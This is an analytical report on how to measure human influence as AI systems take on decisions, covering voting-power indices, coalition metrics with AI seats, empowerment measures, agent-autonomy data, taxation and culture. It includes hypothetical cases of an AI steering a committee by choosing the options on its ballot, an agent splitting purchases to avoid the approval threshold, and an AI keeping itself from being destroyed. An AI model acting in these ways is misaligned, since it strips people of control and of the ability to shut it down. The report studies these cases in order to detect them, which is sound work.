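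An index that lets welfare gains offset lost influence can hide the disempowerment it is meant to detect. Suppose influence can be put on a numerical scale, and welfare rises from 100 to 160 while influence falls from 100 to 50. A simple average rises to 105, which looks like progress. A geometric average falls to 89, but it returns to 100 once welfare reaches 200, with influence still at 50. Consumption has no upper limit, so in a fast-growing economy it can eventually outweigh almost any loss of influence.

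The two changes are also likely to happen together. In the scenario where AI firms do nearly all the work and a tax on them supports every household, the same technology raises consumption and makes people's labour unnecessary. An average would therefore be most reassuring in the case analysts have the greatest need to detect.

An average also leaves out the value of influence as protection against future losses, such as a cut in the payments, because this year's consumption does not include that value.

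A monitoring body can prevent gains in welfare from hiding losses of influence by setting separate minimum levels for each and reporting a breach of either. People may still decide to give up some influence for a higher income, but they can only make that decision knowingly if the loss is reported separately.

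## Turning human influence into something measurable

Setting a minimum level for influence requires some way of measuring it. Counting how often people get what they want will not work, because they may simply be lucky. The political theorist Brian Barry asked in a 1980 article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, and Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you do try. Barry called the total success:

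$$\text{success} = \text{luck} + \text{decisiveness}$$

In Barry's sense, a person who can overcome more opposition has more power. Lukes and Haglund use Mexico and Costa Rica to illustrate the difference between power and luck. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but this makes it luckier, not more powerful.

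Households that live comfortably on payments from an AI tax could be in Mexico's position. If whoever controls the tax raised the payments every year for their own reasons, the households would have high success but no decisiveness.

### The counterfactual test

For a yes-or-no decision, influence (how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different) is the difference between two probabilities:

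$$\text{influence} = \Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{people want yes}) - \Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{people want no})$$

The result is 1 if the decision always follows people's wishes and 0 if their wishes make no difference.

Suppose an AI planning system in one town turns 90% of vacant sites into parks because parks raise property values. The residents like parks, so they get what they want 90% of the time. But the system would build just as many if they didn't, so their influence is zero. In a second town, the council builds a park on 60% of sites when residents want one and on 10% when they don't. These residents get their way less often, but their influence is 0.5, the difference between those two rates. The first town would score higher on a satisfaction survey as long as residents of both towns wanted parks. If they turned against parks, residents would get their way on 10% of sites in the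 first town and 90% in the second.

People can have influence without doing anything. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's ideas, argued that capitalists often get favourable policies without having to act, which he called "systematic luck". Lukes and Haglund reply that politicians need a healthy economy to win elections, so investors constrain them through their normal business. The counterfactual test supports Lukes and Haglund. If governments would respond to investors wanting different policies, investors have influence even in years when they never lobby. The same reasoning applies to the clerks and taxpayers on whom, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, even a dictatorship depends. An indicator that counted only votes, strikes and complaints would miss this kind of influence and its disappearance.

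A harder problem is that power can shape what people want. Lukes and Haglund give censorship as the simplest case. An AI system might build a data centre only if it could first persuade the town to want one. If it succeeded, the formula would give the town an influence of 1, even though the system had chosen the outcome.

### Voting power

Influence is easiest to calculate in a committee, because the rules are written down. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published a method in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s, as Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, recount. The method assumes that every other member votes yes or no at random, as if by tossing a coin. A member is critical when changing their vote would change the result, and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the probability of being critical:

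$$\psi_a = \frac{\eta_a}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of voters and $\eta_a$ is the number of ways the others can vote that make member $a$ critical.

In a five-member committee that decides by majority, the other four members can vote in 16 ways. The fifth member's vote matters only when the others split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16, so $\psi$ is 0.375. The counterfactual test gives the same value, since a proposal passes in 11 of the 16 cases if the member votes yes and in 5 if the member votes no, a difference of 6/16.

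Penrose also showed that a member's chance of being on the winning side is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\psi$, or about 69% here. In Barry's terms, 50 of those percentage points are luck and only 19 are decisiveness, because someone without a vote would also agree with half of the decisions.

Treating votes as coin tosses measures the power that the rules give a member, regardless of who the other members are, but it describes real elections badly. With a million voters, the formula gives each of them a $\psi$ of about 0.0008. The true figure is usually lower, because large elections are close less often than they would be if everyone voted by coin toss.

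Felsenthal and Machover mainly warn against treating influence as a fixed total that members divide among themselves. In one of their examples, three members must all agree to pass a proposal, and a fourth has no vote. Each voter has a $\psi$ of 0.25 and a third of the total. The fourth member then gets a vote, and the rule changes so that any three of the four can pass a proposal. Each original voter's share falls to a quarter, but their $\psi$ rises to 0.375. If the newcomer were an AI system, an analyst who looked only at shares would report that human power had fallen by a quarter, even though each person had become more likely to change the result. But each person would also have lost their veto, because the AI and the other two people could now outvote them.

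### The power to act

A group can also be unable to do anything, even if its members share power equally. The sociologist James Coleman measured this as the power of a body to act, which is the proportion of all possible votes that pass a proposal:

$$A = \frac{\omega}{2^n}$$

Here $\omega$ is the number of winning coalitions, meaning groups large enough to pass a proposal. Coleman also separated a member's power to prevent action (the chance of being critical when a proposal passes) from the power to initiate it (the chance of being critical when a proposal fails). These equal $\psi/2A$ and $\psi/2(1-A)$. For a committee of five:

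| Votes needed | Winning coalitions, out of 32 | Power to act | Each member's $\psi$ | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 6 | 19% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 3% | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.03 |

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) found that the structure of the UN Security Council had nearly immobilized it from the start and that enlarging it made it even less able to act. A rough calculation supports this. Under the original rules, a resolution needed all five permanent members and at least two of the other six, which gives a power to act of 2.8%. After enlargement, it needed all five and at least four of the other ten, which gives 2.6%. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this kind of calculation misstates the rule, because a permanent member can abstain without blocking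 a resolution.

The last row of the table is relevant to proposals that a human should approve every important AI decision. A veto lets people stop almost anything but gives them very little ability to start something new. If people kept only their vetoes, their society could preserve what it had but would struggle to change direction.

### Coalitions of people and AI systems

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, extend this kind of analysis to groups that include AI systems. Their report for the research organization RAND draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. They propose three metrics:

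- **The distribution of decisive coalitions**, or which groups can settle which decisions.
- **The size of minimal coalitions**, which for a coalition $S$ is the number of members, $|S|$.
- **The composition of minimal coalitions**, which can be expressed as the human share, $|S \cap H| / |S|$, where $H$ is the set of human members.

They also identify three routes by which people could lose agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions because AI has automated their roles. If a committee that decides by majority shrinks from five people to three, a minimal coalition shrinks from three people to two, and each remaining member's $\psi$ rises from 0.375 to 0.5. An average that leaves out the two departed members therefore rises, just as average wages can rise when low-paid people lose their jobs.

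In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the deciding group. In agenda control, an AI system has no vote but shapes which options the voters see.

All three can lead towards an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, gives reasons people might not recover from this. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

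The membership of that last coalition is crucial. Five people who must decide everything unanimously also form a single minimal coalition, but all of its members are human. They would have trouble agreeing, but they would not have lost control to AI.

### Two seats out of five

Suppose two seats on a five-member majority committee pass from people to AI systems. Any three members can still settle a decision, so there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each. But only one of these coalitions is now all human. Six consist of two people and one AI, and three consist of one person and both AIs.

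The table continues the process one seat at a time. Its last two columns apply the counterfactual test to the human members as a group. They show how often a proposal passes when all the human members want it and how often it passes when none of them do.

| AI seats | All human | Human majority | AI majority | All AI | Human influence if AIs vote independently | Human influence if AIs vote alike |
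|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With two AI seats, the people can still decide everything if they all agree, so their influence as a group has not fallen. The composition of the coalitions gives an earlier warning. The number of all-human coalitions has already dropped from ten to one, so a single dissenter can stop the people from deciding on their own.

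The third seat makes a much larger difference if the AI systems vote alike, which is plausible if they are copies of the same model. Human members who vote together then go from winning every vote to having no influence. The coalition counts are the same whether the AIs vote alike or independently, so an analyst also needs to know which seats run on the same model.

AIs that share a model can reduce human influence even before AIs take a third seat. If the two AIs on the committee always agree, they act as one member with two votes. Each person's $\psi$ falls from 0.375 to 0.25, while the AI pair has a $\psi$ of 0.75.

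### When an AI chooses the options

Now suppose that humans keep all five seats, but an AI system prepares the ballot. The committee has to decide whether a vacant site should become a library, a park, a data centre or a car park. For simplicity, the members all have the same preferences. If all four options were on the ballot, they would vote for their favourite and get it.

The AI system, however, favours the data centre. It knows the members' preferences and puts only two options to the vote, pairing the data centre with whichever other option they like least. If they rank the library first, followed by the park, the data centre and the car park, it offers them the data centre or the car park. They choose the data centre by five votes to none.

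The data centre now wins in 18 of the 24 possible rankings of the four options, compared with 6 under an open ballot. It loses only when the members rank it last. If every ranking is equally likely, the members' chance of getting their first choice falls from 100% to 25%. They get it only when it is also the AI's favourite, so they never get the library when it is their first choice.

None of the voting measures has changed, and the minutes would record a series of unanimous human decisions. Each member still has a $\psi$ of 0.375, the committee's power to act is still 50%, and all ten minimal coalitions still contain only humans. The figures for the committee with two AI seats would also stay the same if the AI took over its ballot. These measures describe how votes decide between the options on the ballot, and the AI made its decision before the vote.

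Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. Human officials have always prepared shortlists too. Lukes and Haglund note that controlling the agenda can prevent open opposition from appearing. Members who can add their own options to the ballot have some protection, but only if they can think of those options without the AI's help.

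An analyst can repair the voting measures by starting the calculation earlier. For the library to succeed, the AI has to list it and three members have to vote for it. The AI is therefore a sixth participant with a veto:

| | Counting the final vote only | Counting the shortlist too |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a minimal coalition | 3 | 4 |
| Minimal coalitions that include the AI | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
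| Each person's $\psi$ | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| The AI's $\psi$ | None | 0.5 |
| Power to act | 50% | 25% |

The second column treats the AI's choice to list an option as another coin toss, which understates the influence of an AI system that favours one option. Calculating it also requires a record of the options the AI discarded. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers design benchmarks to measure when AI systems shape the options human decision-makers see.

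### Empowerment

Many decisions have no ballot at all, such as whether to change jobs or move house. A measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005 covers these cases by looking at how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. They called it empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the definition as

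$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{I}_{\pi}(a; s')$$

Here $a$ is the person's action, $s'$ is the resulting state of the world and $\pi$ is the probability that they choose each action. $\mathbb{I}$ is the mutual information between action and result, or how much an observer who saw only the result could learn about the action. Empowerment is the largest value the mutual information can take, measured in bits.

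A person with four buttons that reliably produce four different results has 2 bits of empowerment, since $\log_2 4 = 2$. If all four buttons do the same thing, the person has none. If there are two buttons for two results, and each button produces the wrong result 10% of the time, the person has about 0.53 bits.

Unlike the voting measures, empowerment falls when options disappear. If the committee acts as one person, a ballot with four options gives it 2 bits of empowerment, and a ballot that offers only the data centre and the car park gives it 1 bit.

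Empowerment ignores whether the differences between outcomes matter to anyone. Someone who can choose between 1,024 wallpaper patterns has 10 bits of empowerment, while a voter who could single-handedly dismiss the government would have 1. Lukes and Haglund argue that nobody can compare people's overall power without judging which outcomes are significant, and that such judgements are never neutral. Using empowerment also involves a judgement, because it treats all differences as equally important.

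Empowerment also assumes that people can use every option they have. A claimant facing a hundred unlabelled forms may score high on empowerment and still be unable to get a benefit.

### The ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham propose an alternative based on goals. They define a person's capability to attain a goal as roughly the probability of reaching it, with a discount for delay. If $g$ is the set of states of the world in which person $h$'s goal is met, then

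$$C_h^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without reaching } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The discount $\gamma_h$ is a number below 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen next if the person pursues the goal while other people and the AI system behave as expected. Individual power then combines the capabilities for all the goals a person might have:

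$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. It gives extra weight to reliable options, so two goals a person is certain to be able to reach count for more than four that they each have a 50% chance of being able to reach.

A tenant might want to stay in a flat, move nearby, get the rent reduced or buy the place, with capabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The squares of these capabilities add up to 1.88, and the base-2 logarithm of that sum gives the tenant's power, 0.91 bits. If the landlord hands over to an AI system that never negotiates, the capability for getting the rent reduced falls to zero and the tenant's power falls to 0.70 bits. It falls even if the tenant doesn't currently want to negotiate, because the sum covers goals the tenant might have later. This is a major advantage over satisfaction surveys, which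 can be distorted when people adapt to their circumstances.

The measure also allows for human error, so more options are not always better. Heitzig and Potham derive the best menu length for a person who tends to pick the right item but sometimes picks a wrong one. The table uses their model with $\zeta = 2$ and a moderately careful chooser, for whom the best length is about 19 items.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the intended one | Individual power | Empowerment |
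|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |

An AI system that cut the menu from 100 options to 19 would therefore increase this person's power, so shortlisting does not always reduce influence. The committee lost influence because the AI chose which options to remove to bring about its own preferred outcome.

### Adding up across people

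To combine individuals, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to the least powerful:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. If $\xi$ is 1 and two people have 2 bits each, $P$ is 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits while the other rises to 10, their average power rises from 2 bits to 5, but $P$ falls to about zero. If $\xi$ is 3 and one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain by seven other people who started with 1 bit each could make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that setting $\xi$ is a choice about fairness.

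With $\xi$ at 1, doubling the number of people lowers $P$ by 1 bit even if nobody has lost any power, which would be a flaw in a national indicator. Averaging over people inside the logarithm, instead of summing, would correct this.

Combining measures of individual power can also miss what people can do together. One voter has almost no chance of changing a law alone, even in a healthy democracy, so measured individual power might hardly change if elections stopped influencing laws. Heitzig and Potham mention that the same method could measure a group's power to attain shared goals, and this would be closer to what gradual disempowerment threatens.

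$P$ also leaves out how much power AI systems have. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI system that shares its research findings with people who can understand only some of them. The people gain power, but the AI gains more. $P$ could therefore rise throughout a period in which people lose power relative to AI systems.

Its designers intended the measure as a goal for AI systems to pursue, and their own analysis suggests caution about relying on a high score. In one of their simple models, an AI system that tries to increase human power usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. Yet many people would consider the ability to get rid of an AI system an important part of their influence over it.

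### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Data needed | Does it change under agenda control? | Can it be added up across people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual influence | Outcomes when people wanted different things | Yes, if the analyst includes excluded options | No, but it can treat a group as one actor |
| Penrose–Banzhaf $\psi$ | Voting rules and seats | Only if the shortlist counts as a vote | No |
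| Coleman's power to act | Voting rules | Only if the shortlist counts as a vote | It already describes the whole body |
| Coalition metrics | Who can settle each decision, and which members are AI | Only if the shortlist counts as a vote | They can be compared across similar bodies |
| Empowerment | A model of what each action leads to | Yes | Not without a further rule |
| Individual power and $P$ | The same, plus possible goals and how people pursue them | Yes, if the model includes the shortlist | Yes, using a chosen $\xi$ |

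The measures that respond best to agenda control need the most data. Heitzig and Potham have so far applied their measure to small invented situations, and nobody has a model of a whole country good enough to calculate it for one. They warn that convenient but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking.

The coalition metrics are the most practical place to start, because an organization can usually find out whose agreement a decision needs. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Anyone setting such a minimum should specify whether people must be able to decide without AI, or only to stop AI from deciding without them. On the five-seat majority committee, people lose both abilities when AIs take a third seat. If decisions need four votes, people can no longer decide alone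 once AIs hold two seats, but they can still block the AIs until AIs hold four.

Combining the results into one national figure would require weighting each decision by its importance. Otherwise, a hundred all-human committees on office furniture could outweigh one on the use of weapons. Publishing separate figures for each area avoids most of this problem. Counting whoever prepares the shortlist as a member of the coalition lets these figures reflect agenda control.

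## Observing influence in firms, governments, culture and daily AI use

The coalition metrics cover only part of what an analyst needs, because few important decisions have a ballot and a fixed list of voters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest rougher metrics for the economy, culture and the state. Most of these measure how much AI does, which is easier to observe than how much people could still change the result.

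| Proposed metric | What to count | Data in 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share and AI share of GDP | Income from work and from AI | Official figures for labour, none for AI | Cheaper AI lowers its share even if it does more work |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Hires, dismissals, investments, prices and suppliers that AI chooses | No national figures, but some usage data from AI companies | A person may sign whatever the AI recommends |
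| Unsupervised AI spending | Payments that no person approved | Records inside firms and banks | A person may have set the budget, or an AI may have |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centric industries | Profits and company values in each group | Share prices and industry accounts | Share prices reflect hopes about the future |
| Content made mainly by AI | Share of listening, viewing and reading | Figures from a few platforms | AI's share of what people publish can be far larger |
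| Human–AI relationships | How many people have them, how deep they are and what they replace | Surveys and studies of chatbot use | Some apparent attachment is role-play |
| Cultural transmission | Whether ideas and styles reach people from AI or from each other | Academic studies of language | People can copy a phrase without adopting an idea |
| AI's power to persuade | Changes in opinion after contact with AI | Experiments and company safety tests | Effects in a test may fade or differ in daily life |
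| Complexity of legislation | Length, cross-references and reading level | The texts of laws | Laws were growing longer before AI |
| AI in courts, policymaking and security | Decisions that AI drafts, recommends or makes | Public registers in some countries | Registers count systems, not decisions |
| Effectiveness of democracy | Whether policy changes when public opinion does | Polls that researchers match with laws | Citizens may get their way because powerful people agree |

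Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track how influence passes between domains, for example through AI's role in lobbying. American lobbying disclosures list clients, fees and legislation, but they don't record whether an AI system wrote the lobbyists' arguments.

### Decisions inside firms

The closest thing to a count of AI's decisions comes from software development. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

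Combining planning and execution decisions into one "AI share of decisions" would be risky, because the result depends on how finely the classifier divides the work. Suppose a person makes 7 of 10 planning decisions and 2 of 10 execution decisions in a coding session, or 45% of the total. If the classifier divides the same execution work into 90 smaller decisions, the person makes 18 of those and 25 of the 100 overall. AI's share rises from 55% to 75%, although nobody has behaved differently. A national statistic would need a fixed list of decisions, such as dismissals and investments above a certain size.

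The amount of work AI does is a poor indicator of who directs it. In the same data, a typical instruction from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, while one from an expert led to about twelve. Experts delegated more work but were also more likely to get what they wanted, reaching a verified success more than twice as often. People's share of the planning decisions therefore seems a better indicator of influence than the volume of delegated work.

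Even the planning share could overstate users' influence. If Claude proposes two plans and the user picks one, a classifier may credit the user with the decision, although Claude chose the options. The study also excludes sessions in which no person takes part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. People are likely to decide least in those sessions.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, covers a wider range of work. It classes a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmented if the user and Claude work on it together. Anthropic found that 45% of conversations on its chat site were automated in November 2025 and 52% were augmented. Automated conversations were more common in the previous report, but the company changed the product between the two reports, so the reversal may not reflect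 a change in what people wanted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that automation is more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. If that kind of use grows fastest, the overall automated share will rise even if the share within each type of use stays constant.

The June edition of the index also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same kind of task. The median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took a single instruction. Part of the gap remained when the same model did the work, so switching products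 can reduce people's involvement even without a new model.

Delegating a task to AI is different from losing influence. Someone who asks an AI to translate a letter has automated a task and lost nothing important. But if they spend an hour discussing job candidates with Claude and adopt its view of them, they may have given up the decision, even though the conversation counts as augmentation.

Users' own impressions are inconclusive. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that accompanied the June report, people who automated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their autonomy at work, their pay and their job security. Their optimism may be justified, but people who already like AI may also delegate more. The sample was also far from representative: only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers.

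### When a person approves the decision

A firm can report that people approve every important decision without showing that their approval makes any difference. In Anthropic research summarized by the newsletter Latent Space, a person appeared to be involved in about 73% of the actions AI agents took through software tools, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. That involvement could mean careful review or quick approval.

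*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, which could be better supervision than approving each step without reading it. A metric that counted only approvals would record the shift to automatic approval as a loss of control.

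Attention limits how much AI work people can supervise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic's employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for human input. People were therefore still making many decisions, but the delays also give the company a reason to let agents continue without them. Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the agents, so its figures are a better guide to a possible future for other firms than to their present.

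A firm could test its reviewers by planting errors. Suppose a bank's loan officers accept 98% of an AI system's recommendations. The system may be right 98% of the time, or the officers may have stopped reading. To find out, the bank adds 50 fictitious applications with recommendations that clearly break its lending rules. If the officers reject 45 of these, they are probably reviewing what they approve, but if they reject only 4, their approval is little evidence of review. This applies the counterfactual test to the reviewers by checking whether the outcome changes when they ought to want a different one. It would not detect subtler steering, such as an AI that always described one kind of applicant a little more warmly.

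### Spending that nobody approved

Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a budget of $100,000 a month and lets it place any order below $5,000 on its own. In one month it spends $80,000 on small orders, and a manager approves a server for $20,000, so 80% of the spending is unsupervised. If the agent instead buys the same equipment in five orders of $4,000, the figure rises to 100%, and the approval rule no longer keeps a manager involved.

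The share of spending that is unsupervised can also stay the same while the company loses control. If an AI system starts to propose the monthly budget and the finance director accepts every proposal, that share may still be 80%. Firms should therefore record who set the budget and its purpose, as well as who approved each purchase.

Financial trading should be measured separately from ordinary purchases, because adding the two together would make AI appear to control a huge part of the economy. A program that buys and sells the same $1 million of shares 50 times in a day generates $100 million of transactions but allocates only $1 million. The value of the program's holdings at the end of the day is a more sensible measure.

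No official series reports AI agents' spending or whether people approve it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, but not how much they let it spend. Banks and card companies are better placed to collect this data. Visa and Mastercard both announced payment systems for AI agents in 2025, and these systems could record whether a person had confirmed each payment.

### Where governments get their money

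Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by AI profits would depend less on its citizens, like a rentier state funded by oil. It follows that the share of public revenue that comes from work is a relevant metric, though it is not on their list.

In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes brought in about 49% of US federal revenue and payroll taxes about 35%. But income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. If AI companies' share prices soared and investors sold at a profit, income tax revenue would rise even if the government had not become more dependent on work. Analysts therefore need to separate tax on wages from tax on investments, which they can do using tax returns.

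A falling labour share also limits how much a government can raise from work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour could bring in:

$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, so $1-\alpha$ is labour's, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and labour's share falls from 60% to 25%, the ceiling falls from 46% of GDP to 22%. Reaching either ceiling would require taxing wages at 77% or more, so a real government would run short much earlier.

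Irwin and colleagues propose replacing some of the lost revenue with a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax. This could keep the state funded, but it would also make the state less dependent on its workers. Analysts should therefore report a falling share of revenue from work even if the policy succeeds.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. They are closer to relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out.

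Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic than others with similar incomes. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries may have been undemocratic before they found oil. They followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries and began to keep most of the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right and AI profits have similar effects, they would weaken citizens' influence over the state mainly once the state collected them.

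Norway, the usual counterexample, remained democratic after striking oil. But it was already a stable democracy, and it still taxes wages heavily while saving much of its oil income in a fund. Its experience suggests that a country can safely receive a lot of resource income if it keeps relying on its taxpayers. It doesn't show what would happen if wages stopped providing much revenue.

Jonathan Weigel (2020) provides more direct evidence about taxation from an experiment in the Congolese city of Kananga, where a campaign collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods became about five percentage points more likely to attend town hall meetings or submit evaluations of the government. Being asked to pay tax seems to make people demand more from the government, though the experiment does not establish that the government responded.

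The history suggests that the rentier-state argument is plausible but the outcome is not inevitable. It may also understate the risk from AI, because oil-rich rulers still needed human soldiers, police and clerks. The share of government revenue that comes from work is a useful measure of one reason for governments to care about citizens, but evidence about policy is needed to tell whether they act on it.

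### Whether policy follows public opinion

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure this. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among affluent people, at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

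Gilens and Page found that support among middle-income Americans, considered alone, predicted whether a policy change was adopted, but the effect almost disappeared once they added the views of the affluent and of interest groups. The views of the affluent still mattered. A change that one in five of them favoured had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for a change that four in five favoured. Under the counterfactual test, moving from low to high support among the affluent therefore raised the chance of adoption by 27 percentage points, while the same move among middle-income people had roughly no effect.

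Critics doubt that middle-income people have no influence. Rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of the questions, so the data contain few cases that could separate their influence. In simulations, Omar Bashir (2015) found that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people when the two groups' views are so similar. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) looked at the 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The rich got their way on 53% and the middle class on 47%.

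Those percentages don't prove that influence was nearly equal either. Most proposed changes fail, so whichever group opposes a change will usually get the outcome it wants even if nobody listens to it. Gilens and Page also have a fair reply to the point about agreement. If ordinary people get what they want only because affluent people want it too, they have what Barry called luck rather than influence. There is good evidence that affluent Americans had more influence than others, but only weak evidence that others had none.

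An analyst could adapt this method to an AI transition by adding AI companies' positions as a separate variable and checking whether public opinion mattered less over time. The work is slow because researchers have to match polls with laws by hand and, with a four-year window, could not finish judging proposals from 2026 until 2030. Responsiveness could also look high because AI systems had shaped the opinions the government responded to.

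Other political data are available sooner but are less informative. Many US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, but these leave out national security uses, although Kulveit and colleagues specifically name security. An inventory may also list a staff chatbot and a program that selects people for investigation in one line each. *Who's in Charge?* cites an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use chatbots to write speeches. Such an analysis can detect a change in style, but the member may still have chosen the policy that the speech expresses.

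### AI's share of culture

AI's share of music depends heavily on whether it is measured against the tracks a streaming service receives or the tracks people play. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. It also reported AI's share of plays, and found that many plays of AI tracks were fraudulent, meaning that people or programs had faked them, typically to collect royalties.

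| What is counted | AI's share on Deezer |
|---|---|
| New tracks, on peak days | More than 50% |
| Streams | 1–3% |
| Streams without the fraudulent AI plays | About 0.2–0.5% |

The last row is a rough estimate. It uses Deezer's highest fraud figure for 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks, and treats all other streams as real, so it is probably low.

AI makes most newly uploaded music, but hardly anyone listens to it. Kulveit and colleagues ask about widely consumed content, so AI's share of streams fits their question best. Its share of uploads mainly reflects how cheap it has become to make a track, though it could matter to new musicians trying to get noticed among all the others.

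Low listening figures also depend on Deezer's choices to label AI tracks and keep them out of its recommendations. A service that promoted them to the same audience might find a much larger share of listening going to AI tracks. A playlist of songs by human musicians counts as 0% AI even if an algorithm selected every song. To measure that influence, a service would have to publish how much listening starts with its own recommendations and how much starts with a search or a friend's suggestion.

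The label "fully AI-generated" will become less useful as people combine AI and human work. Deezer's count excludes a song with AI-written lyrics and a human singer. If most musicians started working this way, the share of fully AI-generated music could fall while AI's contribution rose.

Influence on how people talk and think is harder to measure. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks and podcasts after its release. This is good evidence that people pick up language from AI, but much weaker evidence that they pick up beliefs, since someone can start saying "delve" without changing an opinion.

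### What happens in individual conversations

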